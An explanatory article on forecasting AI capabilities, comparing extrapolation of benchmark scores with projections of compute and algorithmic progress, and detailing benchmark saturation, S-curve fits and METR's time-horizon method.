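# Forecasting AI capabilities from observed task performance or from compute and algorithmic progress

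## Two ways to forecast what AI systems will be able to do

AI capability forecasting is the attempt to estimate which tasks AI systems will be able to do, and how well. Some forecasters collect opinions, either by surveying researchers or through prediction markets, where people bet on whether something will happen by a given date, while others start from measurements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes both approaches.

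Forecasters who start from measurements have two main ways to predict, for example, what the best AI system will do on a given kind of task a year from now. In performance extrapolation, they measure how well successive systems do on a set of tasks and extend the trend. In input projection, they project what developers will put into AI, mainly computing power and better methods, and estimate the resulting capability.

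### Extending measured scores

Performance extrapolation needs a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. A widely used one is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The forecaster records the best score at each date, fits a curve to the points and extends it to predict the score a year ahead. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 answered about 44% of MMLU correctly in 2020, and that several leading models had passed 86% by 2024.

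A straight line through those two figures rises 10.5 points a year and reaches 107% in 2026, which is impossible. Forecasters therefore often fit an S-curve, which climbs slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the top. One common form assumes that the odds of a correct answer, $p/(1-p)$, grow by the same factor every year. On MMLU the odds went from 0.79 to 6.1 in four years, a factor of about 1.67 a year. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the score would be 91% in 2025 and between 94% and 95% in 2026. A serious forecast would need far more than two points but would follow the same steps.

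A score of 94% raises a different problem, which is that the benchmark is close to saturation, where the best systems score so near the top that the test no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with the index $\exp(-R^2)$, where $R$ is the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models divided by the expected statistical error in that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to the error. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and the best and fifth-best models score 92% and 90%. With the paper's default settings, $R$ is about 0.5 and the index is about 0.78, which counts as high saturation. If the fifth-best model scored 82% instead, the index would fall to about 0.01.

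Of the 60 language-model benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 showed high or very high saturation. This count is uncertain. The index measures only how tightly the leading models' scores cluster, so a test on which they all score only 30% can get a high value. The categories also depend on how one estimates the error. With the ordinary formula for sampling error, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same, but fewer than one in five stayed in the same saturation category. Still, a forecaster can expect many current tests to be of little use for telling the best systems apart.

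The usual remedy is a harder test, but its scores do not continue the old series. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, gives an example of how this limits forecasts. Someone looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013 could have made a fair guess at speech recognition in 2015, but could not have known that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. Researchers have tried to build longer series with measures that have no ceiling at 100%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

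### Projecting what goes into AI

Input projection starts with spending and chips rather than with task performance. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a unit of money buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year as the year before, and investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times a year. Multiplied together, these give about 3.75 times as much computing power each year.

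Only part of that power goes into making new models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much computing the leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models). To predict the size of the next training run, a forecaster has to assume how computing will be divided among these uses.

Developers train a model by running it over large amounts of data to adjust its internal numbers. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates GPT-4's training compute at $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The largest training run on Epoch AI's list of key findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, or 24 times as much. The largest data center at the time could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs in one month,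 according to Lee (2025), *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier (the most advanced) language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Growth by a constant factor is exponential, and it is usually plotted on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplications. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and grows fivefold each year runs 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. These points form a steepening curve on an ordinary axis but a straight line on a logarithmic one, because the step from 1 to 5 is as tall as the step from 125 to 625. If $y = y_0 g^t$, then $\log y = \log y_0 + t \log g$, which is a straight line in $t$ with slope $\log g$. A forecaster can extend the line with a ruler, and a bend in it means that the growth rate has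 changed. The same applies to performance measures without a ceiling, such as METR's time horizon.

Many developers do not publish how much compute they used to train their models. Where details are missing, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. When the institute tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough for a rough list of large models, but using these estimates to predict benchmark scores is circular, because the estimates were themselves derived from benchmark scores.

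The inputs include better methods as well as more compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute developers need to reach the same performance with improved methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which does substantially better on MMLU than GPT-3 did with the same amount of training compute. "Algorithmic" covers more than algorithms here, since much of the gain may come from better training data.

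Estimates of the yearly gain vary a good deal:

| Source | Gain in algorithmic efficiency per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 2.8 times (required compute halves every 8 months) | halving every 5 to 14 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) | about 3 times | 2 to 6 times not ruled out |
| Epoch AI, newsletter | about 10 times, as a best guess | 2 to 50 times |

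The rows do not measure quite the same thing. The halving every eight months covers only pretraining, the first, general stage of training, whereas the newsletter's figure is one writer's judgement and also includes gains in later stages.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. If a developer repeated GPT-4's training run with methods three times as efficient, the training compute would still be $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, but the effective compute would be $6.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP relative to the methods of GPT-4's time. Genewein and colleagues multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth in effective compute a year. The product is sensitive to the algorithmic factor, falling to 7.5 if that factor is 2 and rising to 22.5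 if it is 6.

Forecasters then use scaling laws to estimate capability from effective compute. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error or score to its size or to the amount of compute or data used to train it. The best-known are power laws, in which each doubling of an input cuts the error by the same fraction. If every doubling of compute removed 5% of the remaining error (an invented figure), ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, would leave about 60% of the original error.

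Such laws usually predict a model's error in predicting text, which is a poor guide to whether the model can repair a program. Some researchers therefore fit benchmark scores to compute directly. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* covered 11 model architectures at 36 sizes, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute, and found that overall scores on two broad tests, MMLU and BIG-Bench, followed a fairly smooth S-curve as compute increased. To forecast a year ahead with this method, a forecaster projects next year's effective compute and reads the corresponding score off the curve.

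This last step, translating compute into capability, is the weakest. Genewein and colleagues regard it as the hard part and growth in compute as easier to forecast. Before there were good benchmark data, some forecasters avoided test scores and instead estimated how much compute the human brain uses, an approach called biological anchors.

### Checking and combining the methods

A forecaster can test either method without waiting for new data by running a backtest, which fits the method on earlier data only and scores its predictions against later data that are already known. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, extends the capability trend as it stood in September 2024 and finds that the extension falls slightly below the progress that followed. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues,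 2025) backtests six methods. Some predict a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training compute, while others first predict a general measure of ability and derive the score from that. Described this way, the two approaches look similar, except that one plots progress against time and the other against compute.

Forecasters who extrapolate from observed performance hold that a measured trend already reflects whatever has been driving progress, including causes nobody has identified. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* extends a doubling of the time horizon about every seven months to predict that, in under five years, AI agents will complete a large share of days-long or weeks-long software tasks. Forecasters who project inputs hold that capability follows from compute and methods, so they forecast those first. A change in spending or chip supply can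 then alter the forecast before it affects any test score. Sceptics question both approaches, because input projections also mostly end by predicting test scores, and success on tidy test tasks may not carry over to real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, for example, that 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark does not imply that a model can build functional software.

The first two positions are compatible, and many forecasters combine them. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI systems already do with some minimal competence. For tasks they cannot do at all, there is hardly a trend to extend, so he prefers to reason from the compute, data and algorithms the task requires.

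Forecasters combine the two methods in several ways. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* first examines compute, investment, data, hardware and energy, then forecasts capabilities in fields such as software engineering and mathematics by extrapolating benchmark scores. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model METR's time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms to examine how slower compute growth would affect it. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts from METR's trend but allows for it to slow if chip production, investment or energy runs short, and to speed up if AI systems accelerate AI research.

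Combining the two methods requires systems with both inputs and performance on record, and few systems have both. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found only seven systems with both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon at the 50% success rate. Among the 27 closed systems in his audit, whose developers do not release the trained model, 19 had no compute estimate. None of the 35 systems that anyone can download had a METR time horizon.

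## The case for extrapolating observed task performance

Forecasters can extrapolate a trend in models' scores without knowing the models' training compute. Supporters of this method think forecasters lose very little by leaving compute out. Developers improve their models with more compute, better data, better training methods and more staff, and by letting the finished model do more computation on each question. Whatever helps a model do a task also raises its score on that task, so the trend in scores already reflects every input, including those that outsiders can't observe.

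Suppose a score $S$ depends on inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Its rate of change is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \sum_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{dt}.$$

Input projection requires knowing how fast each major input grows and how strongly the score responds to it. Performance extrapolation requires only the score's overall growth rate, which forecasters can estimate directly from past scores without converting compute into capability. It does assume that this rate will stay roughly steady, on some suitable scale, over the forecast period. The rate can stay steady even if the contributions of individual inputs change, provided that gains from one input increase as gains from another shrink.

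Pimpale and colleagues use a model's release date in this way. They suspect that the date is a good summary of both growing compute and improving algorithms, though they see no inherent reason for it to affect performance. Release dates are also public, unlike most training compute figures.

The assumption that trends will hold steady is most plausible over a year or two, because companies order chips and build data centers well in advance, and a training method that works on one model usually brings further gains on the next. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, who works on METR's measurements, describes about five years of an "extremely robust" trend in the length of tasks that models can complete. Growth rates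 do change, however. When METR fitted its trend to the 2024 and 2025 data alone, the predicted date for month-long tasks moved about 2.5 years earlier. A change of that kind would alter a forecast for next year much less.

### What outsiders cannot see

The strongest practical argument for extrapolating task performance is that developers publish little about their inputs. Costa found no estimate of training compute for any closed model released in 2026 in his sample. He warns against treating these gaps as random, since they depend on how a developer releases its models, what it usually discloses and the date. A compute trend fitted to the remaining models describes the developers who disclose, and they may not be the ones at the frontier.

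Epoch AI's estimates of developers' computing capacity fill only part of the gap, because a company's total does not show how much compute went into any one model. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has also shared the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so this disclosure adds another measure of performance but no information about the inputs.

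Compute is also only one of the inputs. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, borrow a standard formula from economics to relate research output $Y$ to computing capital $K$ and the number of researchers $L$:

$$Y = A\,K^{0.2}L^{0.8}.$$

They based the exponents on payroll's share of research organisations' output, about 80%. With these values, doubling computing with the same staff raises output by about 15%, and doubling staff with the same computing raises it by about 74%. The formula also explains why papers and patents doubled only every ten years while computing doubled every two. Doubling computing every two years contributes $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ doublings of output a year, or one per decade.

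An index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from thousands of machine-learning test scores grew faster than this, doubling about every 2.5 to 3 years. They suggest that AI's share of all computing rose during the period, whereas their data assume a constant share. A forecaster using the formula would have to project that share, the number of researchers and the productivity term $A$, which nobody observes directly. Extrapolating the index requires none of these projections, but the index has only 14 annual observations.

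GPT-5 did better than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, on many useful tasks, such as coding and search, even though Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. On the common scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the improvement was about 0.6 units, as much as the frontier gains in an average year. Transformer, a publication about AI, notes in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that earlier GPT models were each about 100 times larger than the one before, and that continuing the pattern would have required about $10^{27}$ FLOP for GPT-5's pretraining.

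Epoch AI's explanation is post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after pretraining. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer, and these techniques made extra post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's example, a model takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would give about the same performance, cutting the total cost by a factor of about nine. Epoch AI treats these figures as rough because they come from limited data and the saving varies by benchmark.

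A curve that related capability to training compute alone would have placed GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. Forecasters who project inputs can fairly reply that the new techniques improved algorithmic efficiency, which is part of effective compute. But outsiders learned the size of that improvement largely from what the models could do. The compute estimate also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's total spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so total inputs probably rose even though the final run used less compute.

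Epoch AI's analysis also identifies a limit on compute growth that a forecaster looking only at scores would miss. It cites an estimate that developers were scaling up reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. If post-training started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would catch up in eight months, and further growth at that rate would then require multiplying the entire training budget. Epoch AI concluded that the pace could not last much more than a year.

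### From two scores to a forecast

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 5% to 20% in a year. A straight line adds another 15 points and gives 35% for the next year. We could instead fit a straight line to the log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. The odds of success grew by a factor of 4.75, from $0.05/0.95 = 1/19$ to $0.20/0.80 = 1/4$. Another year at the same rate gives odds of 1.19 and a score of about 54%.

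The two forecasts differ by 19 points, and by 35 points a year later. The last column below uses another common S-curve, the probit, which replaces the log-odds with the corresponding point on a normal distribution.

| Year | Straight line | Straight line in log-odds | Straight line in probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 35% | 54% | 48% |
| 3 | 50% | 85% | 78% |
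| 4 | 65% | 96% | 94% |

As in the MMLU example, the S-curve keeps scores between 0% and 100%, for past dates as well as future ones. The straight line gives a score of −10% when extended back a year, while the log-odds line gives about 1%. An S-curve is also what we would expect if a model's ability rises steadily and most tasks are of similar difficulty. The model solves almost no tasks at first, then many in quick succession, and then gains slowly because few are left. On the log-odds line, the score $p$ changes at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is about five times as large at 50% as at 5%. A slow start on a hard benchmark is therefore weak evidence of slow progress.

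The curve gives poor forecasts if the forecaster gets the ceiling wrong. Faulty answer keys can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Epoch AI audited FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, and corrected errors in 42% of them, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. If the true ceiling in the example were 60%, the same two scores would give a forecast of 44% for the next year instead of 54%. The floor matters too, because guessing alone earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. Forecasters usually have to assume these limits. Pimpale and colleagues set the ceiling at 1 for every benchmark except RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, where they used 1.67 because the benchmark's creators thought scores that high were achievable.

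Low scores are also noisy, and the log-odds scale magnifies the noise. On a test with 100 tasks, a score of 5% means five tasks solved. If the model had solved three by chance, the forecast for year 2 would be 67%, and if it had solved seven, the forecast would be 45%. This example uses two data points to show the arithmetic, but a real forecast needs many more.

The scores alone can't show which curve is right. Costa compared six models' results on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, and estimated how much scores on the second changed for each unit of change on the first. A slope of 1 would mean that the new test was harder by a constant amount. He obtained 0.98 in log-odds, 1.04 in probit, 1.31 in plain percentages and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale, so the conclusion about the two tests depends on the scale. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes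 further and advises readers to trust a trend in scores only if the benchmark's units are natural enough, and otherwise to track milestones, or measures such as how much people use AI.

### How quickly single tests run out

Maximum scores were less of a problem for older performance trends in computing. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) collected performance records in fields such as chess and the factoring of large numbers. Chess ratings have no maximum, and there is always a larger number to factor, so these records can be extended for decades. Most language-model tests, however, have a top score. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden fitted S-curves to the benchmark results of GPT-3 and its smaller versions and extended them to larger models. Epoch AI later reported, in its study of MMLU and BIG-Bench, that scores on individual tasks are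 harder to predict than overall scores. Finnveden and Epoch AI both related scores to scale, whereas later forecasters often plotted them against dates.

Three recent tests show how short a single series of scores can be. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Second Thoughts described the leading models of early 2025 as almost completely incapable of solving them, although people often solve them in a few minutes. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, holds an annual contest on a private set of puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in the results of December 4, 2026. The winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, gives the same score. The contest systems were built for the contest, so their scores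 do not track the progress of general-purpose models.

The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, the test moved from fixed puzzles to unfamiliar interactive environments, where a system has to adapt as it goes. The April 2026 revision of the foundation's paper on the test puts the best frontier score at launch at 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for that model on September 3. By December the best score was 81.2%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

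Tier 4 is the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the best score when Tier 4 launched in July 2025 was about 5%, and that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a corrected set of problems. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* gives the same figure for Astra.

| Test | Earlier best score | Later best score | Growth in odds |
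|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, contest | 24.03% (2025) | 91.25% (December 2026) | about 33-fold |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 0.5% (March 2026) | 81.2% (December 2026) | about 860-fold |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | about 770-fold |

The last column treats each score as a success rate. This is only approximate for ARC-AGI-3, which also rewards efficiency. The FrontierMath figures come from two versions of the problem set.

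All three tests rose much faster than the invented benchmark, whose odds grew 4.75-fold a year. ARC-AGI-3 also didn't rise at a constant rate. Extending its log-odds from March and September would have given about 97% in December, and extending a straight line through the scores would have given about 94%, both well above the actual 81.2%. In March, a forecaster had only one score, close to zero, and so had no trend to extend. These tests are extreme cases, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also finds that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months.

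A forecaster who extended only the FrontierMath scores would also learn little about other skills. In Epoch AI's comparison of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 170, on a mathematics version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but scored 164 on the software-engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. None of these scores measure new kinds of capability that current tests don't cover.

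### What a usable set of tasks needs

The log-odds curve gives a rough lifetime for a test. Suppose scores are informative between 5% and 95%, which means between odds of 1/19 and 19. The odds then have room to grow $19^2 = 361$-fold. If they grow by a factor $g$ each year, the test lasts

$$T = \frac{\ln 361}{\ln g}$$

years. That is about 3.8 years at $g = 4.75$, but only 1.7 years at the 33-fold growth of the ARC-AGI-2 contest.

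A longer series therefore needs tasks with a wide range of difficulty. If a second group of tasks is added on which every model's odds of success are 1,000 times lower, the best model will score about 2% on that group when it reaches 95% on the first. The second group is then just becoming useful for measuring progress, so the two groups together remain useful for about twice as long as either alone. The set also needs easy tasks, because early models would all score near zero on hard ones and the trend could not be traced back to them.

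Scoring has to stay fixed, and so does the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages its memory and tools. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's scores tripled, with no change to the model, when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history during a game. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter suited to OpenAI's systems. Three months later, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% with an adapter, according to Faisal. Changing the harness thus raised scores by about 30 to 37 points, while three months of development raised them by fewer than 8. A trend that mixes results from different harnesses could show a large jump even if the models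 had barely changed.

Test designers sometimes have to change a test, even if just to correct it. They can then link the old and new scores by running the same models on both versions. Costa shows that such links can be weak. His comparison of MMLU and MMLU-Pro had six models in common, and could reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1. Detecting a 10% departure would take about 23 models, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same.

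Data contamination, in which test questions turn up in a model's training data, distorts a trend even when the test never changes. Sarma and colleagues list it among the systemic problems of AI benchmarks. In the earlier example of a benchmark score that rose from 5% to 20%, if a tenth of the questions had leaked before the second measurement and the model had answered all of those correctly, the measured score would have been $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 28\%$. The log-odds forecast for the following year would rise from 54% to 74%, because it would project the one-time gain from the leak as a lasting increase in the growth rate.

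Secret questions reduce this risk, but developers can still aim their work at the kind of task a test contains. Sarma and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. In 2026, a model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard with 76 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny for a current AI model. That score shows real skill at the puzzles, but it would be a poor basis for forecasting what AI systems can do on other tasks.

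Finally, a set of tasks needs human reference values, because a percentage has little meaning without them. A model that scores 40% on one test and 10% on another may have done better on the second if its tasks are much harder for people. Costa asks that human baseline studies give people the same tools and time as the models, and report who took part, how expert they were, and the spread of results. Second Thoughts calls the time a skilled person needs an especially convenient reference, since it applies to almost any task and lets forecasters place very different tests on one scale.

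## METR's time horizon, which measures AI by the length of tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon and mainly used the 50% version. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, a larger share of shorter tasks and a smaller share of longer ones.

The time horizon is the amount of human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate, as one of the paper's main authors explains in a later note for METR. Readers often mistake it for the time a model can work unattended, but a model that solves a task usually does so much faster than a person. The horizon applies only to the kind of work METR measured, mostly software and research. The same method gives similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer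 by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly.

### Tasks and human times

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Time for a skilled person | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in a software developer's work |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Varied software tasks |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Machine-learning research engineering |

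One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without changing what it does. METR wrote the very short tasks to measure models from before 2023. Software scores every task.

To measure how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a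 half. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, the researchers had no human attempts to use, so they estimated the time themselves.

### From success rates to a horizon

METR then has each model attempt each task about eight times as an agent, in a harness that lets it run commands and use tools. METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, it sets the pass mark at human performance, which for RE-Bench is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. It also gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that one family can't dominate the result.

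Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. In the original data, a straight line relating success rates to the logarithm of human time had an $R^2$ of about 0.8, meaning that it accounted for about 80% of the variation. METR fits an S-curve to this relationship for each model:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the task's length in human time, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is 50%. The formula is the log-odds line from the previous section with task length in place of the date:

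$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta(\ln h - \ln t)$$

Each doubling of task length therefore lowers the log-odds by the same amount, $b = \beta \ln 2$. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and its log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling. Its chances of success are then:

| Task length | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 0.6 | 65% |
| 60 minutes | 0 | 50% |
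| 2 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 4 hours | −1.2 | 23% |
| 8 hours | −1.8 | 14% |

The horizon at any other success rate $q$ comes from the same curve:

$$h_q = h_{50} \times 2^{-\ln\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/b}$$

An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, or about 12 minutes. This gap is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a fall in log-odds of about 0.54 to 0.69 per doubling of task length.

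The gap was larger for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio is almost 11, so the log-odds of success fell by only about 0.4 per doubling of task length. The Decoder notes that older models had about the same 80% horizon and concludes that Opus 4.5 improved mainly on longer tasks.

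The 80% figure may not support that conclusion. The note for METR explains that the curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately. If a model improves on the hardest tasks, the curve becomes flatter, which can lower the estimated 80% horizon even if the model is no worse at short tasks. Its author would prefer a more flexible curve, but METR has too few tasks to fit one.

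The method cannot measure horizons at very high success rates. In the example above, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 18 seconds, but no data support that number. The note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each range of lengths. Almost all of these tasks would also have to be free of errors. If errors made 2% of them impossible, no model could reach 99% at any length, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

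The curve resembles those used in item response theory, which designers of human exams use to place test-takers and questions on one scale. They usually estimate a question's difficulty from who answers it correctly, whereas METR bases difficulty directly on how long a task takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data on 228 tasks, finds that human time is a good guide to difficulty for AI overall, but with a notable kink in the relationship between 2 and 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues had also seen a jump in success rates between the SWAA tasks, which all take less than a minute, and the longer HCAST tasks, so a single smooth curve fits such data only approximately.

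### The trend line

METR plots each frontier model's horizon against the date on which its developer announced it, then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons:

$$\log_2 h = a + \frac{d}{D}$$

In this equation, $d$ is the release date in days, $a$ is a constant and $D$ is the doubling time. For frontier models released between 2019 and early 2025, the fitted doubling time was 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days), so horizons grew about 3.4-fold a year. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

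Comparing only the first and last models gives a similar doubling time. OpenAI's GPT-2, from February 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and its o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings in about 2,250 days, which is one doubling every 193 days.

METR calculated the confidence interval with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on randomly resampled data to see how much the answer varies. It drew 10,000 samples, each time resampling families of tasks, then tasks within them, then individual runs. Errors in different models' horizons tend to go in the same direction. If METR had chosen tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long, but the slope of the line would hardly change. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the doubling time than in any one model's horizon.

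GPT-2's horizon comes entirely from the short SWAA tasks, which the note for METR describes as lower in quality than some other easy benchmarks. The note's author argues that it doesn't matter much whether GPT-2's true horizon was half a second or three seconds. The doubling time ranges only from about 165 to 203 days even when it is calculated from just two models, which gives GPT-2 far more weight than the full fit does. Kwa and colleagues fitted the 2023–2025 trend without the SWAA tasks and found that it agreed with the trend since 2019.

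METR got a less reassuring result from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with estimates of how long an engineer would need to fix each one. Horizons on it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The people who estimated the times probably underestimated how long the easiest issues take. That would make weak models' horizons too short and the growth from weak to strong models look too fast.

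The researchers also read through failed runs to see what had improved. Of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4, 12 involved repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 failures by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is imperfect because o1 solved more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones.

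### New tasks and corrections in 2026

By the end of 2025, the best models succeeded on much of the original suite. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which kept the method but changed the tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

The change altered METR's horizon estimates for models that had not changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The estimate for Opus 4.5 went from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 5 hours 20 minutes. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend steeper. For example, the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to that of the GPT-4 version whose estimate fell by 35% became 2.4 times as large, equivalent to 1.25 extra doublings.

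METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so show a slightly different trend. The new doubling time is within the confidence interval of the old one, but this is weaker support than it appears, because the interval describes how much the answer might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share many tasks.

In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling error, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The error concerned regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted slopes from becoming too large. If the penalty is too strong, the fitted curve is too flat, which raises the estimated 50% horizon of a model that solves most of the suite. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. If its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, its 50% horizon is 9.9 hours, but if the penalty flattens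 the slope to 0.5, the estimate rises to 13.7 hours. The correction lowered METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

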